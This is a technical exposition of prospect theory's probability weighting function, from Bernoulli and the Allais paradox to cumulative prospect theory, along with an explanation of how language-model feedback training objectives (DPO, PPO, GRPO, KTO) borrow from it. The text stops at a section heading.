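# Prospect theory's probability weighting and its use in machine-learning objectives

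## Expected utility, and how language models are trained on feedback

Prospect theory describes how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced it in 1979, and *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) extended it to gambles with any number of outcomes. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The weights they give outcomes also differ from the stated probabilities. A one per cent chance, for example, usually counts for more than one per cent. A curve called the weighting function describes the size of this difference.

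Machine-learning researchers have borrowed parts of prospect theory for their training objectives, the quantities that training pushes a system to maximise. (A loss is an objective with its sign reversed, so training minimises it.) In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a training loss for language models around gains and losses but left out the probability weighting function. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) aimed to add it. Understanding what either proposal changes requires knowing expected utility theory, which Kahneman and Tversky were arguing against, and the ordinary way of training a language model on feedback.

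### Prospects, expected value and expected utility

A prospect is a gamble, written as a list of outcomes with their probabilities. For example, a player might win 100 dollars with probability 0.8 and lose 100 dollars with probability 0.2. The expected value of a prospect is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, which here is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 dollars. Someone who played this gamble many times would gain about 60 dollars per round on average.

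Early writers on probability took the expected value to be what a gamble was worth, to anyone. Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, a paper of 1738, disagreed. He imagined a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket with even chances of 20,000 ducats and nothing. The expected value is 10,000 ducats, yet Bernoulli saw nothing foolish in the man's selling the ticket for 9,000, and thought a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. His remedy was to average the utility of the money, meaning what it is worth to the person who gets it, in place of the money itself. In modern notation the expected utility of a prospect with outcomes $x_i$ and probabilities $p_i$ is

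$$EU=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

where $u$ is the person's utility function. Bernoulli supposed that an extra ducat adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, which makes $u$ the logarithm of wealth. The logarithm is concave: it flattens as wealth grows, so losing 50 ducats takes away more utility than winning 50 adds.

That curvature is enough to produce caution. In Bernoulli's example, a man with 100 ducats stakes 50 of them at even odds, so he will end with either 50 or 150. His expected wealth is still 100, but with logarithmic utility his position is worth only as much to him as having √(50 × 150), a little under 87 ducats, for certain. This sure amount is the certainty equivalent of the prospect, and a person whose certainty equivalents fall below expected values is risk-averse. The calculation weights each outcome by its undistorted probability of one half. For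 a man who starts with 200 ducats, the same bet has a certainty equivalent only about 6 ducats below his expected wealth, because the curve bends less over that range.

Bernoulli also worked through an insurance case. A Petersburg merchant is waiting for a cargo worth 10,000 rubles on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. His expected loss is 500 rubles and the insurer charges 800, so he should refuse if he goes by expected value. With logarithmic utility, he should buy the insurance unless he has more than about 5,043 rubles apart from the cargo. Prospect theory can instead explain the purchase by the excessive weight people give to the small chance of a wreck, so the purchase alone does not show which explanation is right.

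### The axioms, and what they leave open

Bernoulli assumed that sensible people judge prospects by their expected utility. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this from conditions on preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four conditions: a person can compare any two prospects; the comparisons do not run in circles; a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth taking; and preferences obey independence. A person meets all four if and only if the expected value of some utility function ranks prospects as that person does.

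Independence is the condition that matters most here. If you like B at least as well as A, you should like a mixture of B and any third option C at least as well as a mixture of A and C in the same proportions. For example, someone who prefers a week in Cardiff to a week in Amsterdam might choose between two coin tosses. Both give a week in Bangkok on heads, but on tails one gives Cardiff and the other Amsterdam. This person should prefer the toss that offers Cardiff. Replacing Bangkok with a week at home in both tosses should not change that preference, because heads still gives the same outcome in both and so is no reason to prefer either.

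Expected utility is therefore linear in probability, so raising the chance of a prize from 10 to 11 per cent adds as much as raising it from 99 to 100 per cent. Many people do not choose that way in the problems the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, and the weighting function is one attempt to describe their choices.

The axioms do not fix the shape of $u$, so Liu and colleagues are mistaken when they write that an agent who meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms would have to be offered the expected value of the 100-dollar gamble above, 60 dollars, to forgo it. That holds only if utility is linear in money, at least over the range of the gamble. Someone with 200 dollars and logarithmic utility would give up the gamble for about 41 dollars without breaking any axiom. With 10,000 dollars, the same person would want about 59.70 dollars, because the utility curve is nearly straight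 over so small a stake. Their derivations do not depend on the claim, but it obscures the purpose of a theory of distorted probability, because a person who takes less than 60 dollars may have a concave utility function and an accurate sense of the odds. As Tversky and Kahneman point out, attitudes to risk in expected utility theory depend only on the utility function, whereas in their own theory they depend jointly on the value function and the weighting function.

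Expected utility has served both as a descriptive theory of choice, about what people do, and as a normative one, about what they should do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), it still has wide support as a normative theory, but researchers no longer generally accept it as a description. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility as a normative theory, though the theory still prevails. Kahneman and Tversky offered prospect theory as a description of how people choose, so an engineer who uses it as a training objective needs some further reason to make it a target.

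### Policy, reference model and log-ratio

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole output $y$, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

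Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make an output with probability 0.09. The product shrinks quickly as the output gets longer. If each of a hundred tokens has probability 0.5, the whole output has probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

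Training on feedback starts from a model that can already write. Developers keep two copies of it. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the copy whose parameters $\theta$ training changes. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the copy against which they measure the change, and gradient updates do not touch it, though some methods replace it from time to time with a newer copy of the policy. The log-ratio compares the two on a given output:

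$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose training raises the probability of the first token in the three-token output above from 0.5 to 0.6 and that of the second from 0.2 to 0.3, and leaves the third unchanged. The output's probability rises from 0.09 to 0.162, a ratio of 1.8, so the log-ratio is about 0.59 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If training makes an output less likely, its log-ratio is negative.

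A positive log-ratio means that the output has become more likely than it was under the reference model, whether or not the output is good or benefits a reader. Ethayarajh and colleagues and Liu and colleagues nevertheless treat this number as the gain or loss, where Kahneman and Tversky used sums of money.

### Reward models and the penalty for drifting

Feedback often arrives as comparisons: somebody reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks one. Call the preferred output $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. A reward model is a model that learns from many such choices to give any output a single score, $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, which goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry model, ties the chance of a preference to the gap between two scores:

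$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scored output has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 3, about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities. The scores therefore have no natural zero to separate good outputs from bad ones.

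With the reward model in place, the standard objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own outputs on prompts from a dataset $D$. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and here it equals the average log-ratio over the policy's own outputs. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting. At $\beta$ = 0.1, an output with a score of 2 and a log-ratio of 5 contributes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

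The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates what people want. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that a policy trained only to maximize the score may lose other desirable qualities, such as grammatical text. Lambert reports that the penalty has become less common as developers have moved towards tasks like mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and that many training set-ups for reasoning models now omit it.

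The reward term is an expected value as defined earlier. Its outcomes are scores, and its weights are the policy's own probabilities, without any distortion.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. It relies on a known solution to the objective above. The best possible policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this means that the reward of an output equals $\beta$ times its log-ratio under the best policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison between two outputs for the same prompt that extra term cancels, so one can put log-ratios into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of scores. With $h(x,y)$ for the log-ratio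 of output $y$ on prompt $x$, and an average over the comparisons in the dataset $D$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Minimising this loss widens the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected outputs. The loss depends only on that gap, so log-ratios of +1 and −1 give the same loss as −1 and −3. Lambert describes the second pattern, where both outputs become less likely and the rejected one falls further, as familiar. The preferred output can therefore finish with a negative log-ratio, which would make it a loss if one reads log-ratios as gains and losses.

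### The clipped ratio in PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) both sample outputs from the policy, score them, and raise or lower each token's probability according to its advantage, $A$, which measures how much better the result was than expected. PPO estimates the advantage with a separate network that predicts the reward from each point in the text. GRPO drops that network and samples several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers to a sum are right (reward 1) and two are wrong (reward 0), the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every token in a right answer gets an advantage of +1 and every token in a wrong answer gets −1.

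The two methods share a device that limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version of the policy that wrote the batch. For each token, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

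where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearer end of the range. Take $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 and a token that had probability 0.10 when the policy wrote it.

| Probability now | Ratio | Term if the advantage is +1 | Term if the advantage is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.7 (update raises the probability) | −0.8 (no update) |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 (update raises the probability) | −1.0 (update lowers the probability) |
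| 0.13 | 1.3 | 1.2 (no update) | −1.3 (update lowers the probability) |

At a probability of 0.13, the ratio is 1.3. For a token from a good answer, the unclipped term is 1.3 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. Raising the probability further doesn't change this value, so training on this token no longer raises it. For a token from a bad answer, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2, so the minimum is −1.3 and training keeps lowering the probability. Clipping therefore stops an update only when the policy has already moved far enough in the direction given by the sign of the advantage.

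The clip is meant to keep training stable. Lambert explains that without a limit, a ratio far from 1 can cause a destructively large update. On the first update after each new batch, the current policy and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the same model, so every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. It can take effect on later updates, and developers commonly make one to four updates per batch.

The limit applies to the ratio, whatever the size of the probability. A token whose probability began at 0.001 reaches the upper limit at 0.0012, and one that began at 0.5 reaches it at 0.6. One that began at 0.9 cannot reach it, because that would require a probability of 1.08.

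A GRPO objective usually also contains a KL penalty, so it involves two comparison models: $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which developers refresh with each batch, and a fixed copy, such as the initial model. Liu and colleagues call $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the reference model and the fixed copy the baseline, but in the paper that introduced GRPO, "reference" means the fixed copy.

### Offline and online training

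In offline training, the outputs exist before training begins. They may come from people, other models, or an earlier version of the policy. In online training, the current policy writes new outputs, a reward model or a checking program scores them, the policy is updated, and the cycle repeats. "On-policy" strictly means that the outputs come from the policy's current version, though Lambert observes that writers on preference training often also use it for outputs the same model produced before that stage of training began. Liu and colleagues use "online" for training that is both online and on-policy, and "offline" for training that is neither.

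DPO is usually offline, and PPO and GRPO are online by design, but the loss can be chosen separately from the source of the data. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to fresh outputs. Conversely, Ethayarajh and colleagues define an offline variant of PPO that uses a fixed dataset. It gives preferred outputs a reward of +1 and the others −1, and keeps the initial reference model as $\pi_{\text{old}}$ throughout. Online training is slower and less stable, largely because the policy has to keep generating text for something else to score.

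The source of the data also determines the probabilities used to weight outputs in the average that training maximises. Online training weights each output by how often the policy produces it, while offline training weights it by how often it appears in the dataset. The dataset may contain many answers that the policy would almost never give and few of those it gives very often.

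## The 1979 experiments on small chances and sure things

Maurice Allais's best-known problem, which he devised in 1952, is a pair of choices that many people answer in a way expected utility theory cannot reproduce, whatever their utility function. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the amounts in millions of francs:

- 100 for certain, or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500, an 89 per cent chance of 100 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing;
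- an 11 per cent chance of 100, or a 10 per cent chance of 500.

Allais claimed that very prudent people take the certain 100 in the first pair and the chance of 500 in the second. If the utility of nothing is zero, preferring the certain 100 means that $u(100)>0.10\,u(500)+0.89\,u(100)$, or $0.11\,u(100)>0.10\,u(500)$. Preferring the chance of 500 in the second pair means the reverse, $0.10\,u(500)>0.11\,u(100)$. The second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of 100 removed from both options, so by the independence axiom a person should prefer the corresponding option in both.

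Allais meant this as an argument about how a rational person may choose. According to Mongin, people began to read it purely as an experimental finding in the late 1970s. Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility, himself gave the answers that violate the theory when Allais questioned him in Paris in 1952. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that he decided on reflection that he had made a mistake, so he kept his axioms and changed his answers.

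### Certain gains

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, gave students and university staff a version of Allais's problem and more than a dozen others. The payoffs were hypothetical sums in Israeli pounds, at a time when the median family took home about 3,000 pounds a month. Respondents answered anonymously and were told that there was no correct answer. Kahneman and Tversky knew that using hypothetical payoffs was a weakness, but thought the alternatives no better, because laboratory gambles for real money usually had small stakes and many near-identical rounds. They assumed that people often know how they would choose if the money were real.

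In Kahneman and Tversky's version of Allais's problem, 72 people chose between 2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The gamble has the higher expected value, 2,409, but 82 per cent chose the certain sum. Removing a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 from both options leaves a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 against a 33 per cent chance of 2,500. Given this second choice, 83 per cent preferred the chance of 2,500.

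Kahneman and Tversky report that 61 per cent of people made both majority choices. That does not quite fit their other figures, which imply at least 65 per cent if the same 72 people answered both problems. Either number is high for the time. Mongin puts the rate of violations in other early experiments between 27 and 42 per cent, and suspects that Kahneman and Tversky chose their amounts artfully. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports 59 per cent (17 people of 29) for one of those experiments, by Slovic and Tversky in 1974.

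A simpler pair of problems shows the pattern. Of 95 people, 80 per cent preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky then divided both probabilities by four, so the choice was between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. This time 65 per cent chose the chance of 4,000. Under expected utility, the first preference requires $u(3{,}000)/u(4{,}000)$ to be more than 0.8 and the second requires it to be less.

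People give certain outcomes too much weight relative to merely probable ones, which Kahneman and Tversky called the certainty effect. The effect also occurs when the outcomes are not money. When 72 people chose between a certain one-week tour of England and a 50 per cent chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy, 78 per cent chose the certain week. When the chances were 10 per cent for the one-week tour and 5 per cent for the three-week tour, 67 per cent chose the longer tour.

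A similar reversal occurs when neither option is certain, so certainty cannot be the whole explanation. Of 66 people, 86 per cent preferred a 90 per cent chance of 3,000 to a 45 per cent chance of 6,000, but 73 per cent preferred a 0.1 per cent chance of 6,000 to a 0.2 per cent chance of 3,000. One chance is twice the other in both problems, but when both chances were tiny, people seem to have cared less about the difference between them than about the difference between the prizes.

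### The same choices with losses

Kahneman and Tversky then turned the gains into losses. The table gives the percentage of people who chose the option with the larger amount.

| Larger amount | Smaller amount | People | Chose larger amount, gains | Chose larger amount, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 at 80% | 3,000 for certain | 95 | 80% chance of gain: 20 | 80% chance of loss: 92 |
| 4,000 at 20% | 3,000 at 25% | 95 | 65 | 42 |
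| 6,000 at 45% | 3,000 at 90% | 66 | 14 | 92 |
| 6,000 at 0.1% | 3,000 at 0.2% | 66 | 73 | 30 |

The majority preference reverses between gains and losses in every row, which Kahneman and Tversky called the reflection effect. The evidence is weakest in the second row, where the 58 per cent who preferred the smaller loss were not a statistically significant majority.

The top row rules out one obvious explanation of the certainty effect, that people like a high average and dislike variability. A certain loss of 3,000 has no variability and is smaller than the average loss of 3,200 from an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. Someone with those preferences would accept the certain loss, but 92 per cent of participants chose the gamble. Certainty makes a gain more attractive and a loss more unpleasant.

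Whether people regard a result as a gain or a loss can depend on the wording. One group of 70 imagined receiving 1,000 and then choosing between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. A second group, of 68, imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were therefore choosing between ending with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 84 per cent took the certain 1,500, while in the second 69 per cent gambled. Respondents apparently ignored the initial gift because both options included it. Expected utility, applied to total wealth as Bernoulli did, cannot explain this result.

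### Editing and the value function

Kahneman and Tversky's original version of prospect theory divides a choice into two phases. In the editing phase, the person simplifies the prospects. This includes coding outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, adding together the chances of identical outcomes, rounding numbers, discarding extremely unlikely outcomes and ignoring whatever the options share.

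Cancelling, or ignoring what two options share, can change a decision. In one problem, a player has a 75 per cent chance of going out in the first round with nothing. Anyone who survives gets either 3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but must choose between them before the game begins. Overall, the choice is between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. Most people preferred the chance of 4,000 when the options were stated that way, but 78 per cent of the 141 people who saw the two-round version chose the 3,000. They seem to have ignored the first round and treated the 3,000 as certain.

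The reference point is usually what a person has now, but it can be what that person expected to have. Kahneman and Tversky imagine someone who has just lost 2,000 in business and is offered either 1,000 for certain or an even chance of 2,000. If this person still measures outcomes from their wealth before the loss, the choice is between a certain loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000, and the gamble becomes more tempting. The theory has no general rule for locating the reference point, and the result of editing can depend on the order of the steps.

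In the evaluation phase, the person gives each edited prospect a score and takes the highest. For a prospect that pays $x$ with probability $p$, $y$ with probability $q$ and otherwise nothing, the score is

$$V=w(p)\,v(x)+w(q)\,v(y),\qquad v(0)=0,\quad w(0)=0,\quad w(1)=1$$

where $v$ is the value function and $w$ is the weighting function. (The 1979 paper writes π for the weighting function; $w$ is the letter of the 1992 version.) If both outcomes are gains, or both are losses, and one of them must happen, the person first sets aside the part that is certain. A 25 per cent chance of 400 with a 75 per cent chance of 100 then scores $v(100)+w(0.25)\,[v(400)-v(100)]$.

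The value function is concave for gains, so the step from 100 to 200 feels larger than the step from 1,100 to 1,200. It is usually convex for losses, because sensitivity also diminishes as losses grow. To test this, Kahneman and Tversky asked 68 people to choose between a 25 per cent chance of 6,000 and a prospect with a 25 per cent chance of 4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of 2,000. The 82 per cent majority chose the second prospect. Every probability is the same, so $w(0.25)$ cancels and their choice implies that $v(6{,}000)<v(4{,}000)+v(2{,}000)$. When the same amounts were losses, 70 per cent of 64 people preferred the 25 per cent chance of losing 6,000.

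The function is also steeper for losses, a property now called loss aversion. Most people dislike an even chance of winning or losing the same sum $x$. Both outcomes carry the weight $w(0.5)$, so people dislike the bet because $v(x)+v(-x)<0$, meaning that losing $x$ hurts more than winning it pleases. If the difference in slope persists down to the smallest amounts, the function has a kink at the reference point.

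The 1979 paper offers less evidence for loss aversion than for the certainty effect. None of its numbered problems includes a gamble that mixes a gain with a loss. Kahneman and Tversky relied instead on the general unpopularity of such gambles and on Fishburn and Kochenberger's analysis of utility functions from thirty business decision makers. With one exception, those functions were considerably steeper for losses than for gains.

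### A one-in-a-thousand chance

In one problem, 72 per cent of 72 people preferred a 0.1 per cent chance of winning 5,000 to a certain gain of 5. In another, 83 per cent of 72 people preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 5,000. The two options in each problem have the same expected value. The first preference is like buying a lottery ticket, and the second is like buying insurance.

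According to the theory, a person who prefers the lottery ticket gives it the higher score:

$$w(0.001)\,v(5{,}000)>v(5)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w(0.001)>\frac{v(5)}{v(5{,}000)}$$

A concave curve that starts from zero lies on or above the straight line joining zero to any later point on it. Five is a thousandth of 5,000, so $v(5)$ must be at least a thousandth of $v(5{,}000)$. The fraction on the right is therefore at least 0.001, and the decision weight $w(0.001)$ must exceed 0.001. A more sharply curved value function requires a larger weight. If value were the square root of money, for example, $w(0.001)$ would have to exceed about 0.032.

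For losses, let $f(x)=-v(-x)$ be how bad a loss of $x$ feels. Choosing the certain loss means the risk feels worse, so $w(0.001)\,f(5{,}000)>f(5)$. Since $v$ is convex for losses, $f$ is concave, and the same steps give $w(0.001)>0.001$.

Both derivations depend on the assumed shape of $v$. Someone whose utility rose more than proportionally between 5 and 5,000 might buy the ticket without distorting the odds, and Bernoulli's merchant bought insurance because his utility was concave over losses. The split-prize problems support Kahneman and Tversky's assumption, but only for amounts between 2,000 and 6,000. The stakes also matter, because five pounds was only about a six-hundredth of a family's monthly income and respondents did not actually give it up.

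Kahneman and Tversky assume that respondents accepted the stated probability of one in a thousand, so overweighting describes how much that chance affected their choices, not how likely they believed it was. Overestimating how often rare events happen is a separate error, though outside the laboratory both can increase the effect of those events on people's choices.

### Moderate chances, and the ends of the curve

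For larger probabilities the weights fall short. Applying the scoring formula to the two majority choices in the version of Allais's problem gives

$$[1-w(0.66)]\,v(2{,}400)>w(0.33)\,v(2{,}500)>w(0.34)\,v(2{,}400)$$

and so $w(0.34)+w(0.66)<1$. Two chances that together make a certainty receive less weight than the certainty does. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that this holds for every pair of complementary probabilities, and called it subcertainty.

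The choices between 3,000 and 4,000 add a condition on ratios. Taking the certain 3,000 requires $v(3{,}000)/v(4{,}000)$ to exceed $w(0.8)$, while taking the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 requires it to be below $w(0.20)/w(0.25)$. With undistorted weights both limits would be 0.8, so no ratio could meet both conditions. The ratio of the weights for 20 and 25 per cent must therefore be closer to 1 than the ratio for 80 and 100 per cent.

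Removing a risk should therefore be worth more to people than an equal reduction that leaves some risk. Kahneman and Tversky borrow an example from Zeckhauser, in which a person forced to play Russian roulette can pay to have one bullet removed. Most people feel they would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, though each removal lowers the probability of death by one chance in six.

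They also asked 95 Stanford students about an insurance policy at half the usual premium. After an accident, the customer would have an even chance of paying the other half and being covered, or of getting the premium back and receiving nothing for the loss. They told the students to assume that full insurance was only just worth its price. Under expected utility with a concave $u$, anyone in that position should want the half-price policy, but 80 per cent refused it.

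Kahneman and Tversky drew a hypothetical weighting function without giving a formula for it, and they left the curve undefined near 0 and 1. They suggested that there may be a smallest weight people can give an event if they give it any at all, which would make the curve jump as soon as the probability rises above zero. But people may also round a tiny chance down to zero, or a very high one up to certainty, while editing. A highly unlikely event is then either ignored or overweighted, and the theory does not specify which. They acknowledged evidence that people sometimes entirely ignore small probabilities of disaster, and they kept the same reservation in 1992. The experiments therefore do not justify assuming that people overweight a one-in-a-million chance because they overweight a one-in-a-thousand chance.

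### How a worse gamble can score higher

The 1979 formula has another flaw, which does not depend on how it treats probabilities near 0 and 1. It applies $w$ to each outcome's probability separately, so dividing one prize into two slightly different prizes can increase the total weight. For example, if $w(0.05)=0.08$ and $w(0.10)=0.13$, replacing a 10% chance of one prize with 5% chances of two slightly different prizes raises the total weight from 0.13 to 0.16.

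| Prospect (otherwise nothing) | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 100 dollars | 0.13 × 100 | 13.00 |
| 5% chance of 100 dollars and 5% chance of 99 dollars | 0.08 × 100 + 0.08 × 99 | 15.92 |

The lower prospect is worse because it has the same overall chance of a prize, but half of that chance pays a dollar less. Yet it scores higher, because its two weights of 0.08 add up to more than 0.13. This violates stochastic dominance, the principle that a person should not prefer one prospect to another that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome. A concave value function would not correct this, since it brings the values of 99 and 100 dollars closer together.

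Kahneman and Tversky recognized the problem and proposed that people notice and reject dominated options during editing, before scoring them. That prevents a direct choice of the worse gamble, but a third option can still lead to a violation indirectly. With the numbers above, a person would prefer the split gamble to a certain 14 dollars, and the certain 14 dollars to the plain 10 per cent chance of 100. In a direct comparison, the same person would notice that the plain gamble is better than the split one and choose it, which would make the preferences circular.

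The scores become absurd when a gamble has many outcomes. For example, a gamble might offer nineteen different prizes between 99 and 100 dollars, each with a 5 per cent chance, and a 5 per cent chance of nothing. Each prize gets a weight of 0.08, so the gamble scores more than 150, while a certain 100 dollars scores 100. The 1979 equations covered at most two nonzero outcomes, but Kahneman and Tversky had said that extending them to any number was straightforward.

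In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman gave two reasons for revising the theory: it allowed violations of dominance, and it had trouble with gambles that have many outcomes. They could have kept weighting each outcome separately by relying on editing and rescaling the weights to add up to one, but they adopted rank-dependent weighting, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the others. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman report that people obey dominance when it is easy to see and often violate it when it is not. The revised theory can no longer explain those violations.

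## The 1992 experiment and the fitted weighting curve

The 1979 formula applied $w$ to each outcome's probability separately, so dividing a prize in two could raise a gamble's score. The economist John Quiggin published a way to avoid this in 1982. In *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty*, Quiggin (2022) recalls that he and many other readers noticed a similar flaw in a model Handa had published in 1977. While trying to correct it, he came to think that an outcome's weight should depend on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability.

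Quiggin gave the example of a worker whose wage is equally likely to be any amount, to the cent, between $20,000.01 and $21,000, and who also has a one-in-100,000 chance of winning a job that pays $1 million. The probability of earning exactly $20,439.72 is also one in 100,000. Quiggin thought it reasonable to weight the million differently from the ordinary wage, but a formula based only on each outcome's own probability has to weight them equally.

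### Weighting by rank

Suppose that all the outcomes of a prospect are gains, and list them from best to worst as $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$. The decision weight of outcome $i$ under rank-dependent weighting is

$$d_i=w(p_1+\dots+p_i)-w(p_1+\dots+p_{i-1})$$

The best outcome has weight $w(p_1)$. The weight of every other outcome is the increase in $w$ when its probability is added to the total probability of all better outcomes. The weights add up to $w(1)$, which is 1.

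The split gamble offers a 5 per cent chance of 100 dollars and a 5 per cent chance of 99. With the earlier figures, $w(0.05)=0.08$ and $w(0.10)=0.13$, the 100 dollars now has a weight of 0.08 and the 99 dollars a weight of 0.13 − 0.08 = 0.05. The gamble scores 12.95, just below the 13 of a plain 10 per cent chance of 100. The gamble with nineteen prizes between 99 and 100 dollars now scores less than a certain 100, as it should.

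Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, explains the repair with a picture in which each outcome is a column. The column's height is the payoff and its width is the weight, so the total area is the score. Under the 1979 formula, both columns of the split gamble are 0.08 wide, and the score grows towards 16 as the 99-dollar prize rises towards 100 dollars. When the two prizes become equal, they count as one outcome with a 10 per cent chance, so their combined width falls from 0.16 to 0.13 and the score drops to 13. Under rank-dependent weighting, the combined width is 0.13 even when the prizes differ, so the score does not drop when they become equal.

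The general argument takes one line of algebra. Rearranging the weighted sum, with $v(x_{n+1})$ set to zero, gives

$$\sum_i d_i\,v(x_i)=\sum_i w(p_1+\dots+p_i)\,\big[v(x_i)-v(x_{i+1})\big]$$

Each bracket is the increase in value from one outcome to the next better one, and its multiplier depends on the probability of reaching at least the better outcome. A dominating prospect is at least as likely to reach every level, and $w$ is increasing, so the dominating prospect can never score lower. Quiggin's formula was sound, but his derivation of it from axioms was not, and Quiggin and Wakker (1994) corrected the derivation in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*.

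### Cumulative prospect theory

Quiggin's theory has no reference point. Tversky and Kahneman kept theirs, and applied rank-dependent weighting separately on each side of it. For a gain, the relevant probability is the chance of doing at least this well. For a loss, it is the chance of doing at least this badly:

$$d^{+}(x)=w^{+}\big(P(\text{at least as good as }x)\big)-w^{+}\big(P(\text{better than }x)\big)$$

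$$d^{-}(x)=w^{-}\big(P(\text{at least as bad as }x)\big)-w^{-}\big(P(\text{worse than }x)\big)$$

The largest gain and the largest loss therefore each come first in their own list. The CPT value of the prospect is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its decision weight. CPT stands for "cumulative prospect theory", Tversky and Kahneman's name for the revised version.

To fit the theory to data they needed formulas for both functions. For the value function they chose a power function with a steeper branch for losses:

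$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & x<0\end{cases}$$

This form implies that multiplying all the stakes by ten multiplies the certainty equivalent by ten, which was roughly true of their data. (They allowed a separate exponent for losses, but the two estimates came out the same.) For the weighting function they chose

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

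If $\gamma$ is 1, $w(p)$ equals $p$. Lower values, within the range people show, bend the curve into an inverse S-shape.

Tversky and Kahneman derived that shape from diminishing sensitivity, the same principle from which they derived the curvature of the value function. People notice a change less the further it is from a natural boundary, and probability has two, impossibility and certainty. With $\gamma$ = 0.61, raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 10 per cent adds 0.19 to its weight and raising it from 90 to 100 per cent adds 0.29, but raising it from 30 to 40 per cent adds only 0.05.

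### Twenty-five students and 56 gambles

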